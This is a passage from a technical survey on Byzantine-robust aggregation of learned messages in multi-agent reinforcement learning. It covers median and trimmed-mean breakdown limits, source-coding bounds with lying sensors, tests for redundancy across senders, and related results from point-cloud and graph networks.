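The median has the same breakdown point in all three codes, three liars out of five. What differs is where the honest values lie. Sort the four honest values so that $h_1\le h_2\le h_3\le h_4$, and let the liar send $\ell$. If $\ell$ is below $h_2$, the third-smallest of the five values is $h_2$. If $\ell$ is above $h_3$, it is $h_3$. Otherwise it is $\ell$ itself. So

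$$\mathrm{med}=\min\big(\max(\ell,h_2),\,h_3\big)$$

and the median always stays between the second and third honest values. With two liars and three honest senders, it can reach any point between the smallest and the largest honest value.

For the trimmed mean with $b=1$, one liar can move the output anywhere between $(h_1+h_2+h_3)/3$ and $(h_2+h_3+h_4)/3$, a range one third as wide as the honest spread. Neither aggregator always limits the liar more. If the honest values are −1, −1, +1 and +1, the liar can move the median by up to 2 and the trimmed mean by up to 0.67. If they are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the liar can't move the median but can move the trimmed mean by up to 0.33.

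*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) states the dependence on honest spread formally. It compares an aggregator's output with the mean of the honest inputs and bounds the squared distance by $\kappa$ times the honest inputs' variance. For a coordinate-wise median with $f$ liars among $n$ senders,

$$\kappa=4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$$

The bound on $\kappa$ is 7.1 for one liar among five and 36 for two. The first figure is loose, because a direct calculation gives $\kappa=1$. Bracketing is the worst case. If the four honest senders send −1, −1, +1 and +1, their values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the fifth sender can push the median to either end by lying.

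No aggregator can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 1/3 here. To see why, suppose four senders report 0 and one reports 1. If the 1 is a lie, the honest values don't vary, so the output has to be 0. If one of the zeros is the lie instead, the aggregator receives the same messages, so it has to output 0 again, even though the sender of the 1 is honest. The honest mean is then 1/4 and the honest variance 3/16, so the squared error is 1/16, one third of the variance.

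These limits apply separately in each coordinate. If the liar has a range of $g$ in each of 64 coordinates, it can move the combined vector by $\sqrt{64}\,g=8g$. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) derives the same $\sqrt d$ factor for the coordinate-wise median in $d$ coordinates. Attackers can exploit disagreement among honest agents. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) presents attacks on gradient aggregation that made median-type rules fail when honest workers held different kinds of data.

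In those systems the data set the honest spread. In a communicating team the encoders set it, and they may learn to widen it.

### Facts that only one sender knows

A different aggregator wouldn't solve the problem of private facts. Suppose only sender 5 can see whether a pedestrian is on the road, and the receiver has no other information about it. Sender 5 can send the same message truthfully when there is a pedestrian and falsely when the road is clear. The receiver gets the same five messages in both situations, so any function of them, whether a median, attention or a trained network, gives the same output. The receiver must therefore either act on sender 5's false reports as well as its true ones, or miss real pedestrians. A digital signature wouldn't help, because it proves only who sent the message.

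In *Communication with Adversarial Users*, Cai, Deppe and Sangwan (2026) present it as a general rule that, on a channel with dishonest users, a receiver can reliably recover a quantity only if that quantity has the same value under every explanation that fits the receiver's observations.

*Byzantine Distributed Function Computation* (Anilkumar, Sangwan and colleagues, 2025) identifies exactly which functions meet this condition when up to $s$ senders may lie. The receiver must compute the function almost correctly or name a liar. With a single sender, it can recover only the part of the report that is statistically related to its own observations. For example, if a sender reports a car's distance and colour and the receiver has a noisy distance sensor, the receiver can check the distances but not the colours. The check compares long sequences of reports with what honest reporting would produce,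 so it can't show whether a particular report is true.

If two senders see the same bit and report different values, the receiver knows that one of them lied but not which. If three senders see the bit and at most one lies, the majority is right.

Discarding outliers is a poor general rule. As Brito and Baquero (2026) point out in *When Latent Agents Lie*, an honest language-model agent can be an outlier because it saw evidence that the others did not. In their tests, removing one essential agent made 10 of 21 correct answers wrong.

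### Limits from source coding

Keeping the messages separate would at least stop one sender from corrupting another's report. Kosut and Tong (2007), in *Distributed Source Coding in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors*, studied how many bits this takes. Their sensors observe related quantities, encode them separately and send them to one decoder, while some "traitors" send whatever they like. The decoder must reconstruct what every honest sensor saw, but it may not know which sensors are honest. A fact that only one honest sensor observed therefore arrives intact, though a traitor's false report may arrive with it. A median doesn't guarantee that such a fact survives, but a receiver still can't act on it safely without knowing which report is honest.

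Without traitors, Slepian–Wolf coding, a standard method for related sources, removes the overlap between the sensors' messages and so needs only the joint entropy $H(X_1\cdots X_m)$, the number of bits required to describe all $m$ observations together. But if sensor 1 describes its observation in full and sensor 2 sends only the bits the decoder can't infer from sensor 1's report, a lie by sensor 1 also corrupts the decoder's estimate of what sensor 2 saw. The same could happen in a team whose encoders, given limited message space, learn not to repeat each other.

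With one traitor, the minimum becomes

$$H(X_1\cdots X_m)+\max_{i,j}I(X_i;X_j\mid\text{all other observations})$$

The second term is the largest amount of information that any two sensors share beyond what the rest can supply. Suppose there are three sensors, and each pair shares one bit that the third doesn't have. If all three are honest, the team needs 3 bits. If one may be a traitor, it needs 4, because when two sensors disagree about the bit they share, the decoder has to collect both versions. A bit that all three sensors know doesn't add to the total in this way.

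To reach this minimum, the decoder must decide during transmission how much each sensor sends. Learned messages usually have a fixed length and come from a deterministic encoder. *Variable-Rate Distributed Source Coding in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* (Kosut and Tong, 2007) gives a stricter condition for such codes. With $t$ traitors among $m$ sensors, the messages of any $m-2t$ sensors must be long enough to describe everything those sensors saw. For five sensors and one traitor, this applies to every group of three. With two traitors, it applies to each sensor alone, so the team can't shorten its messages by exploiting overlap in what the sensors saw.

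Another result shows how much several senders can deliver when they know exactly the same facts. Halbawi, Ho and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Reed-Solomon Codes for Simple Multiple Access Networks*, consider relays that each send one symbol to a receiver, with up to $z$ of them lying. Facts known to $k$ relays can carry at most $k-2z$ symbols:

| Informed senders | Symbols with one liar | Symbols with two liars |
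|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |

Five senders that know the same three numbers can use them as the coefficients of a quadratic curve, and each can report the curve's height at a different position. If one sender lies, the other four reported points are still on the true curve, and no other quadratic passes through four of the five. The receiver can therefore recover all three numbers. With the same five messages, a median would recover only one number but tolerate two liars, and one number is the most that five such messages can carry if two of the senders may lie.

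The limit also applies when agents' knowledge partly overlaps. *Multiple-access Network Information-flow and Correction Codes* (Dikaliotis, 2010) established it for several independent sources. In an example from Halbawi and colleagues, seven relays each know one or two of three sources and together can deliver five numbers even if one relay sends false values. Their decoder relies on exact symbols, but agents' estimates of the same scene usually differ slightly.

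A median of five messages may need more witnesses than the theoretical minimum to protect a fact from one liar. If uninformed senders report 0 by default, an alarm of 1 needs three honest witnesses to get through, so it takes four witnesses to allow for one of them lying. Three are enough if the two uninformed senders send −1 and +1, because those messages cancel out and leave the median of the three witnesses. This bracketing can therefore help protect a fact that several senders know, as well as transmit one that only one sender knows.

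### Spreading a fact through relays

A team can add a round of messages so that more agents report a private fact. If sender 5 tells its teammates about the pedestrian and all five then report it, the median is 1, and it remains 1 even if two of the relaying teammates lie. In the relaying round, the agents have to keep the incoming messages separate, because a median would discard the lone report before anyone could repeat it.

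In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each agent sends its message to its neighbours and then forwards the messages it received from them. For each teammate, the receiver collects at most one copy per neighbour and accepts the most frequent version only if at least $r-F$ copies match, where $r$ is the number of separate routes of one or two steps between the two agents and $F$ is the largest number of transmissions an attacker can corrupt in one time step. If $r$ is greater than $2F$, the true version is always the only one to reach this threshold. In a fully connected team of six, each agent gets five copies of a teammate's message, one direct and four relayed, so three matching copies are enough when $F=2$.

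The scheme filters the parameters of the agents' value and reward estimates, not learned messages, but in principle it could carry learned vectors too. During honest training every copy matches, so the gradient could run from the accepted vector to its original sender as if there were no filter. Agents would have to forward vectors unchanged, because re-encoded copies wouldn't match. Each agent in the team of six would also have to send every neighbour six vectors instead of one.

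More seriously, the scheme assumes that agents are honest and that an attacker controls only the links between them. If an agent starts a false report, honest relays copy it and give it as much support as a true one. The team could require reports from $m+1$ separate observers before relaying a fact, so that $m$ liars couldn't invent one. But then a true report from a lone observer wouldn't be relayed.

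### What could push encoders toward shared estimates

Agents need overlapping observations, since they can't agree about something only one of them sees. But overlap reduces coverage. If each of five agents sees three cells of a grid, the team covers 15 cells without overlap but only five if three agents watch each cell. The agents also need a common frame of reference. Two cars at different distances from an obstacle would report different distances, but they could agree on its position on a map. Overlap and a shared frame make redundancy possible, but the encoders may still use brackets to send private facts.

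Simulated liars make private facts less valuable to the team, which pushes the encoders toward redundancy but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose that in one episode in four, a randomly chosen sender reports −1 or +1 with equal probability. A value sent between brackets is then lost in three fifths of those episodes, or 15% of all episodes, while a shared estimate is never lost. If a false value is no worse than a missing one, the team still does better using the coordinate for a private fact when that fact is worth at least 1.18 times as much as the shared estimate. If a false value does as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold is 1.43.

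The receiver may adapt instead of the encoders. Hu and colleagues note that training with impaired communication can teach policies to use reliable messages and suppress impaired ones. A receiver that stops using a coordinate can't be misled by false values there, but the team loses whatever information the coordinate carried.

A loss that penalizes disagreement acts on the encoders directly. With five honest senders, the most one liar can do is move the median to the second- or fourth-ranked value, so a penalty can target the distance between those two:

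$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{\mathrm{E}\big[(x_{(4),k}-x_{(2),k})^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{med}_k)+\epsilon}$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the expectation and variance are taken over a batch of situations. Without the denominator, encoders could lower the penalty by sending constants, which carry no information. They could also shrink all their messages and let the receiver scale them back up, while a liar could still use the full range. For a private value spread evenly between brackets at −1 and +1, the ratio is 12. For shared distance estimates that differ by 0.1 metres and have a standard deviation of 1 metre across situations, it is 0.01.

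This penalty doesn't affect the highest and lowest senders, so it can't help a sender that the median never selects. Penalizing the variance of all five values would affect such a sender, but it would also push a lone pedestrian report toward its teammates' values, even though that report already has no effect on the median.

A median outputs one number per coordinate whether the facts are private or shared, and none of these measures changes that. Their drawback is that some private facts lose their coordinates. Longer messages could make room for these facts, and existing messages may have unused room. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), agents still learned their tasks with heavily compressed messages. A designer could also apply the penalty to only some coordinates and leave the rest for private facts. The policy would then need training with false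 values in the unpenalized coordinates, so that it learns to use them only where a lie would do limited harm.

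## Testing whether the senders learned redundant messages

Clean return can't show whether a penalty or simulated liars have made the messages redundant, because a team that uses brackets can earn as much as one that shares estimates. Four measurements on the trained team can help test this. The figures for particular codes are hand calculations for five senders.

### Replacing senders one by one

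The most direct test removes the information from one sender, then from two, and so on, and records the return each time. Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, ran a similar test within a single message, masking up to five of its ten symbols and averaging over ten choices of which symbols to mask. With five senders there are only 32 combinations, so an experimenter can try them all and report the worst result as well as the average. The worst result matters because if four senders repeat one another and the fifth alone carries something essential, four of the five single removals look harmless.

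The result depends on how the experimenter removes a sender. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) warn in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that setting its message to zero is risky. Neural networks are so sensitive to unfamiliar inputs that a policy may fail on zeros even if the messages never contained anything useful. Dropping the message leaves the median with four values. In the ring of brackets described earlier, with PyTorch's lower median, dropping one sender destroys three of the five private values: the sender's own and two others whose brackets no longer balance.

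A better method is to replace a message with one the same sender sent at another moment, which looks normal to the receiver but is out of date. In the ring, this destroys only the sender's own value, since its brackets never change. Each further substitution destroys one more value, so the return falls steadily. The curve is different when the senders share an estimate. If all five report a rare hazard, an outdated report almost always reads 0. When the hazard is present, the median therefore stays at 1 after one or two substitutions and drops to 0 after the third.

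A gentle curve doesn't mean that lies are harmless, because outdated brackets are identical to current ones and a liar's would be different. Measuring the damage a liar can do still requires a learned attacker.

### Reading each sender's message alone

A probe is a small network, often a linear layer, trained to predict a known fact from a message. Training one probe per sender shows how many senders include the fact in their messages. Protecting a fact from one liar takes three informed senders, or four if the others report 0 by default, so the accuracy of the third- or fourth-best probe matters more than the best or average accuracy.

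Two comparisons make the scores easier to interpret. A probe on each sender's raw observation shows whether the fact was available to that sender. If the hazard appears in three senders' observations but in only one message, the encoders have discarded available redundancy. A probe on messages from untrained encoders shows how much information the messages would carry without any learning. This baseline can be high. In the games that Lowe and colleagues studied, the mutual information between a sender's message and its next action was 0.171 with an untrained message layer and 0.202 with a trained one.

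Five perfect probes don't show that a median can use the messages, because each sender may encode the same information differently. One sender might signal a hazard with a high value in coordinate 3 and another with a low value in coordinate 7. Each probe would learn its own sender's code, but the median would discard both reports. The experimenter should therefore also train a probe on one sender's messages and test it on another's. Separate encoders may well fail this test. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) paired senders with receivers from other training runs of the same task, and the success rate fell from 0.980 to 0.144. Senders are more likely to use the same code if their encoders train with the same receiver, and most likely if they share an encoder.

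Partial information decomposition offers a more formal measure. It splits what two messages reveal about a fact into a part that both carry, a part unique to each, and a part available only from the two together. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), a common choice for the shared part is the minimum mutual information:

$$\mathrm{Red}(X_1,X_2;Y)=\min\big(I(X_1;Y),\,I(X_2;Y)\big)$$

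The formula can give a positive redundancy when there is none. If $Y$ consists of two independent bits and each sender sends a different one, both terms equal one bit, so the formula gives one bit of redundancy even though the messages share no information. Testing one yes-or-no fact at a time avoids this particular error.

### Honest spread and selection frequency

Probes need labelled facts, but the next measurement needs only the recorded messages. For coordinate $k$, it divides the average honest spread by the standard deviation of the median across moments:

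$$S_k=\frac{\mathrm{E}\big[\max_i x_{i,k}-\min_i x_{i,k}\big]}{\mathrm{SD}(\mathrm{med}_k)}$$

If the senders' distance estimates lie within 0.3 metres of each other and the distance varies with a standard deviation of 1 metre, $S_k$ is 0.3. $S_k$ is about 3.5 for a private value spread evenly between brackets at −1 and +1. A low value means that the senders agree on something that changes, but it may be useless to the receiver. For example, if every sender reports the time since the episode began, $S_k$ is near zero and the receiver learns nothing it couldn't get from its own clock. The average can also hide rare events, so it is worth calculating the spread separately for moments when only some senders can see a hazard.

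Selection frequency helps to tell the codes apart. With shared estimates and similar noise, the median picks each sender about 20% of the time in every coordinate. With brackets, it always picks the same sender. The experimenter must compute the frequencies separately for each coordinate, because in the ring each sender supplies one coordinate in five, so the pooled frequencies are also 20%. Equal frequencies don't prove redundancy, because five unrelated numbers drawn from the same distribution would each be the median equally often, though with a wide spread.

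The table shows what the measurements would give for several teams. The last two columns refer to a single coordinate.

| Team | Loss when one sender is out of date | Loss when all are | Senders carrying each fact | $S_k$ | Most-selected sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared estimates | little or none | large | 5 | 0.3 | about 20% |
| Ring of brackets | one fact in five | large | 1 | 3.5 | 100% |
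| One coordinate per sender | none | none | 1 | undefined | arbitrary (ties) |
| Constant messages | none | none | 0 | undefined | arbitrary (ties) |
| Shared estimates, receiver ignores them | none | none | 5 | 0.3 | about 20% |

### Teams that look redundant but don't communicate

A team whose senders all emit the same constant looks perfectly robust, even though its messages carry no information. The honest senders' messages have zero spread, no minority of dishonest senders can move the median, and replacing a sender changes nothing. Encoders could learn to do this if training penalizes disagreement, or if the receiver never learns to use their messages. This failure is easy to detect because the median doesn't vary over time and every probe performs at chance.

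A receiver that ignores its messages is harder to detect, because the messages themselves may be informative. Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signaling, in which an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which messages change what another agent does. They trained pairs of agents on games with random payoffs. Each round, the agents saw a new table of payoffs, exchanged messages, and then chose actions, which determined both rewards according to the table. Unlike those of a cooperative team, the agents' interests only partly coincided.

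A sender's messages can predict its own next action even when they communicate nothing. Lowe and colleagues found that the link between messages and actions was just as strong when they replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, throughout training (0.198 against 0.202 in games with two actions per agent). The link arose because the same hidden layers fed both the action and the message. With separate networks, the figure fell to 0.028. CommNet's hidden vectors also serve both purposes, so a probe might find informative messages there for the same reason.

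To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues changed the incoming message while holding the rest of the receiver's input fixed, and recorded how its action probabilities changed. They call this measure the causal influence of communication. It was within 2% of its value when messages have no effect in 89.3% of games with two actions and 99.9% of those with eight. They calculate it separately for each game because averaging over games can hide listening. For example, if a message leads the receiver to turn left in half the games and right in the other half, its effects cancel in the average.

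This measure needs a change before it can work on a median-trained team. If five senders agree, altering one message barely moves the median, so every sender appears to have almost no influence. That is exactly what a redundant code should achieve, and it looks the same as a receiver that ignores everyone. The experimenter should instead change the combined vector. Let $o$ be the receiver's own observation, $c'$ a combined vector from another moment, and $\bar\pi(\cdot\mid o)$ the receiver's action probabilities averaged over many such vectors. The influence of the whole team is then

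$$\mathrm{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid o,c')\;\big\|\;\bar\pi(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big]$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The result is zero if the receiver ignores the combined vector. A positive result shows that the receiver reacts but not that the reaction helps, since an outdated vector may clash with what the receiver sees. Comparing rewards with the baseline team trained without communication, as Lowe and colleagues also recommend, avoids that problem.

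Chauhan and Bera's experiments show that agents can earn a high return without using messages. In each of their simulated tasks, one agent saw a hidden variable with four possible values, and the other had to act on it. When two humanoids carried an object by fixed handles, they succeeded 99.9% of the time without messages, because each could feel where the other was going. When two arms moved an object from which one of them could learn nothing about the target, a hand-designed sender with two bits per decision raised success from 49.4% to 93.6%. A learned sender with the same two bits reached only 56.2%, which was not significantly better than sending no messages over 25 training runs. If these teams had been larger, replacing senders one by one would have produced a nearly flat curve in both tasks, even though the messages were not redundant.

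The learned sender failed because training hadn't discovered a code. Success rose to 85.7% when training started from a receiver that had already learned to interpret the hand-designed sender. A median-trained team that seems to ignore its messages may have the same problem, so a flat curve with no team influence is a reason to revisit the training procedure before attributing the result to the aggregator.

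### Encoders that adapt to noise

Senders add redundancy when a channel damages their messages during training, at least when one sender is paired with one listener. In experiments by Vital and colleagues, the sender saw a photograph and sent ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, and the listener had to find the photograph among many candidates. In the noisy version, the channel had a fixed probability of replacing each symbol with an "unknown" marker. No gradient passed through the channel, and both agents learned only from whether the listener had chosen correctly.

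Vital and colleagues trained pairs of agents with 1,024 candidates and tested them with 4,096. When no symbols were masked in the test, pairs trained without masking and pairs trained with 50% masking were both right 97% of the time. When half the symbols were masked on average, accuracy fell to 6% for the pairs trained without masking and 68% for those trained with it. In the test that masked a fixed number of symbols, pairs trained with masking were right about 75% of the time with five symbols missing, roughly the same as the other pairs with one missing. In the codes learned without masking, losing the first symbol reduced accuracy more than losing any other.

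Redundancy lowered accuracy on a clean channel unless the training task was hard enough. When pairs trained with just 16 candidates and were tested on a clean channel with 1,024, those trained with noise were right 55% of the time, against 67% for those trained without it. The redundancy also protected only against the kind of damage the agents had trained on. When Vital and colleagues added noise to the images instead of the symbols, noise-trained pairs had no advantage. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) raises the same limitation for this line of work, in which agents learn redundancy against a noise distribution that the designer anticipated.

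In *Towards Learning to Speak and Hear Through Multi-Agent Communication*, Eloff, Räsänen and colleagues (2021) studied agents that communicate by sound. A speaker had to convey four attributes, each with five possible values. It chose up to eight vowels, a speech synthesiser turned them into audio, and the channel added background noise and the echo of a real room. The researchers compared these speakers with one trained to send symbols over a clean channel.

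| Speaker | Repeated pairs of vowels per utterance | Repeated triples |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean symbols | 1.62 | 0.28 |
| Trained on sound, fixed speech recogniser | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| Trained on sound, listener learns to hear | 2.07 | 0.55 |

The speaker with the fixed recogniser also used fewer different vowels per utterance, 3.65 compared with 4.07. In an echoing stairway with background noise, its listener identified 64.0% of attributes correctly, compared with 54.4% for the pair trained on clean symbols. On a perfect channel, the listener did slightly worse, at 95.0% against 99.8%.

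Repetition is weaker evidence of redundancy than the masking test, because a speaker can repeat a pair of vowels as filler. The count of single repeated vowels was even slightly lower for the speaker trained on sound (2.89) than for the one trained on symbols (3.19), which is the opposite of what redundancy would predict. Still, one of the two sound-trained speakers repeated less than the other, and Eloff and colleagues suggest that this was because its listener could learn to hear, which made repetition less necessary. A median-trained team might behave similarly, with a flexible receiver compensating for problems that the encoders could have solved.

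In both experiments, the redundancy is within one sender's message. This helps when noise destroys part of a message, but a lying agent controls all ten symbols or all eight vowels and can make every copy false. Redundancy protects against liars only if different senders send the same fact.

The two kinds of redundancy can also vary independently. *Revisiting Communication Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from the Dimensional Analysis Perspective* (2025) trains receivers to combine their messages into a vector and remove overlap between its dimensions. Five senders could agree closely on every dimension of such a vector while each dimension carried a different fact, and a median would work well in that case.

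### Robust pooling in point-cloud networks

Classifiers for 3D point clouds are closer in structure to a team of agents. A point cloud is a set of points in space, usually sampled from an object's surface. PointNet, a widely used classifier, runs the same small encoder on every point, pools the resulting vectors one coordinate at a time, and classifies the object from the pooled vector. The encoder, pooling step and final classifier correspond to a team's shared message encoder, aggregator and policy, and each point corresponds to a sender.

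Gould, Hartley and Campbell (2019), in *Deep Declarative Networks*, replaced PointNet's usual maximum with a layer that outputs the value with the smallest total penalty:

$$y=\arg\min_u\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(u-x_i)$$

A quadratic penalty gives the mean. An absolute-value penalty would give the median, but they didn't test it. The closest penalty they tested was the Huber penalty, which is quadratic up to a distance of 1 and linear beyond it, and the pseudo-Huber penalty is a smooth version of it. The Welsch and truncated quadratic penalties level off, so a point far from the rest has little or no effect. In the running example, Huber and truncated quadratic pooling both give the mean, 1.28, when every sender is honest. If the last sender reports 100, Huber pooling gives 1.35 and truncated quadratic pooling gives 1.10.

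Each object in the data set had 2,048 points and belonged to one of 40 types. Gould and colleagues replaced some of the points with outliers drawn at random from the ball that enclosed the object. They trained one set of networks with the same share of outliers as in the test, and the other on clean objects. The table gives the percentage of objects that each network classified correctly.

| Outliers in training | Outliers in test | Max | Mean | Pseudo-Huber | Huber | Welsch | Truncated quadratic |
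|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 88.4 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 86.3 | 86.1 | 85.4 |
| 10% | 10% | 79.4 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 85.5 | 86.6 | 85.5 |
| 20% | 20% | 76.2 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 85.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 72.0 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 83.9 |
| 90% | 90% | 29.7 | 61.7 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| 0% | 1% | 32.6 | 84.9 | 84.7 | 86.4 | 86.2 | 85.3 |
| 0% | 10% | 6.5 | 83.9 | 84.6 | 85.3 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
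| 0% | 20% | 6.0 | 79.6 | 82.8 | 81.1 | 84.7 | 84.9 |
| 0% | 30% | 5.6 | 70.9 | 74.2 | 72.2 | 77.6 | 83.2 |
| 0% | 40% | 5.4 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 55.4 | 63.1 | 75.6 |
| 0% | 50% | 4.9 | 32.9 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 44.1 | 57.9 |
| 0% | 60% | 4.4 | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.1 | 27.1 | 30.6 |

With 70% or more outliers in the test and none in training, every network scored below 15%.

The results on clean objects suggest that sparse gradients need not prevent accurate training. Max pooling passes the gradient in each coordinate to only one of 2,048 points, yet the network that used it was the most accurate. Truncated quadratic pooling gives no gradient to any input more than 1 away from the output, but it still did slightly better than the mean. However, all the points share one encoder, and sharing an encoder was also the main remedy for sparse gradients in agent teams.

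At 50% outliers, training with outliers mattered more than the choice of pooling layer. For a network trained on clean objects, changing from the mean to truncated quadratic pooling raised accuracy from 32.9% to 57.9%. Keeping the mean and training with outliers raised it to 84.0%, and truncated quadratic pooling then gave no further improvement (83.9%). This suggests that encoders can learn to reduce much of the effect of corruption when it is present in training, for instance by giving points in unlikely places features that disturb the average less.

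The classifier may have helped compensate for the outliers. When half the points are replaced, the mean gives equal weight to the average of the object's remaining points and the average of about 1,000 random points. The random points' average is nearly the same for every object, so a classifier trained with outliers can learn to correct for it. Gould and colleagues didn't test the encoder and classifier separately.

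Neither explanation applies well to lying teammates. An outlier is a false input that passes through the trained encoder, so the encoder determines what reaches the pooling layer. A liar skips the encoder and writes its message directly. It can also choose the most harmful value, whereas the outliers were random. With only five senders, its effect doesn't average out. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* also rules out preparing for liars this way, because its problem statement doesn't let the receiver train against their actual behaviour.

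The results apply more directly to an honest agent with a faulty camera, whose false observations still go through its encoder. A test of a trained team should therefore corrupt observations and messages in separate runs, because a team that copes with corrupted observations may have no protection against corrupted messages.

Mukhaimar, Tennakoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Pooling through the Data Mode*, found that neither mean nor median pooling removed the effect of 50% outliers in PointNet, and that the two gave very similar outputs. At that level, the median has no majority of clean points to rely on. *Robust Point Cloud Processing through Positional Embedding* (2023), which uses a different encoder, found that networks with mean and median pooling stayed accurate under random noise and background outliers, while those with max pooling failed.

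In the same 2023 paper, training a point encoder only on clean data lowered a mean-pooling network's error rate on clean objects but raised it on corrupted ones. With the trained encoder, the error rate was 11.2% on clean objects and 37.7% on corrupted ones. With a randomly initialised encoder, the rates were 15.6% and 23.3%.

Mukhaimar and colleagues proposed pooling by the mode, the value around which the most inputs cluster. In an agent team, this would be safe only if the senders had learned to agree. If three honest senders report 0, 5 and 10 and two liars both report 1,000, the mode is 1,000, whereas the median is 10. Truncated quadratic pooling fails in the same way.

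### Redundancy across median-trained senders

No published experiment appears to have trained a team's message encoders through a median or trimmed mean and then measured redundancy across the senders. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* is among the closest recent work. Its agents trained with lossy compression of their messages and adapted by using a narrower range of values. But the receivers combined messages by attention, and each agent's messages were analyzed separately.

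The experiments on noisy channels suggest that senders add redundancy when they can't predict which part of a message will be lost. Training with simulated liars or random message subsets creates that uncertainty, unlike training through a median with only honest messages. Redundancy across senders, if it develops, is therefore more likely in teams trained with liars or random subsets.

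## Comparing the trained team with one trained on averages

Even a team with fully redundant messages may earn less reward than one that averages, because a median discards part of what honest senders report. The size of the loss depends on what the senders know and how well their encoders adapt. There appear to be no published measurements of this loss in agent teams, so the evidence comes from statistics, graph networks and a robust form of attention. Figures without a citation are again hand calculations.

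### The price when every sender reports the same quantity

Suppose five teammates estimate the same distance, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma$. The error variance is $0.200\sigma^2$ for the mean, $0.227\sigma^2$ for the trimmed mean with $b=1$, and $0.287\sigma^2$ for the median. An estimator's efficiency is the mean's variance divided by the estimator's variance, so the trimmed mean is about 88% efficient and the median about 70%. A median of five messages is about as accurate as a mean of 3.5 messages.

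The median's efficiency is 74% with three senders and 67% with nine, and it approaches $2/\pi$, about 64%, as the team grows. The trimmed mean with $b=1$ approaches 100%, because two dropped messages matter less in a larger team. With four messages, the average of the two middle values is 84% efficient, but the lower one, which PyTorch returns as the median, is 69% efficient. The lower value is also $0.30\sigma$ too low on average, though a receiver can learn to correct that.

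Return may differ by much less than these percentages. If $\sigma$ is 10 centimetres, the typical error is 4.5 centimetres for the mean and 5.4 for the median, and a car approaching an obstacle would probably brake at the same point with either. The gap also narrows when the senders share errors, for instance by using the same faulty map. If half of each sender's error variance is common to the whole team, the median's efficiency rises to 93%.

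The shape of the errors matters more than the size of the team. With five senders, the efficiencies are:

| Distribution of errors | Trimmed mean, $b=1$ | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (spread evenly over an interval) | 66% | 47% |
| Normal | 88% | 70% |
| Laplace (mostly small, occasionally large) | 124% | 114% |

A team whose cameras are usually accurate but sometimes badly wrong could therefore gain clean return by switching from a mean to a median.

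### How learned encoders change the price

Encoders can avoid the loss when the receiver needs only a yes-or-no answer. If five senders independently judge whether a hazard is present, each is right 80% of the time, and each sends 1 or 0, the majority is right 94% of the time. The receiver can find the majority from the median as easily as from the mean.

The receiver can also infer from the mean how large the majority is, which matters when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a hazard is present half the time, and the team loses 10 points for missing one and 1 point for a false alarm. A receiver with the mean does best to stop when at least two of the five senders report a hazard, and the team loses 0.16 points on average. A receiver with the median stops only when at least three do, and the average loss is 0.32. If one sender always sends 1, the median becomes 1 as soon as two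 of the other four report a hazard. This lowers the average loss to 0.23, even though the team has given up one observer. If the sensors give graded readings, the team can keep all five observers and have every encoder report a hazard on weaker evidence.

For a numerical estimate, encoders can recover all the efficiency lost by using a median, but only by giving up the median's protection. Repeating the estimate in more coordinates doesn't help if every sender applies the same increasing function, because the same sender then holds the middle rank in all of them. The ring of brackets described earlier delivers all five estimates separately, so the receiver can average them with no loss of efficiency. But if the true value is 0 and messages range from −1 to +1, one liar can push its own coordinate and two others to +1, which moves the receiver's average by 0.6, compared with only 0.2 for an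 ordinary mean. A median-trained team that matches a mean-trained one on clean return may therefore be less robust.

Using a median instead of a mean can lose more accuracy when each agent observes something the others don't, and better sensors don't reduce this loss. Suppose the receiver needs the average demand across five districts, each observed by one agent, and demand varies independently between districts with a normal distribution. If every agent measures its district perfectly, the mean of their measurements gives the answer exactly, but the median accounts for only about 70% of the variation in that average. The median is even less informative if the receiver needs to know the demand in one particular district.

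### Trained medians in graph networks

Graph networks provide the closest trained comparisons. In the experiments below, each node is a scientific paper, each link is a citation, and the network classifies papers by topic. An attacker adds or removes citations after training. It can choose which papers become neighbours but can't write their vectors directly, so it has less freedom than a lying agent.

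A standard graph convolutional network (GCN) takes a weighted mean over each node's neighbours. In *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) replaced this mean with a coordinate-wise median or a trimmed mean and trained each version on four citation graphs. To test robustness, they changed one to five of a target paper's own citations and combined the resulting accuracies into a score that gives larger attacks more weight. The table shows this score divided by its maximum of 15, which makes it a weighted average accuracy.

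| Graph | Clean: mean | Clean: trimmed | Clean: median | Attacked: mean | Attacked: trimmed | Attacked: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 13.7% | 30.0% | 30.6% |
| Cora-ML | 86.0% | 85.7% | 86.1% | 19.7% | 36.7% | 37.9% |
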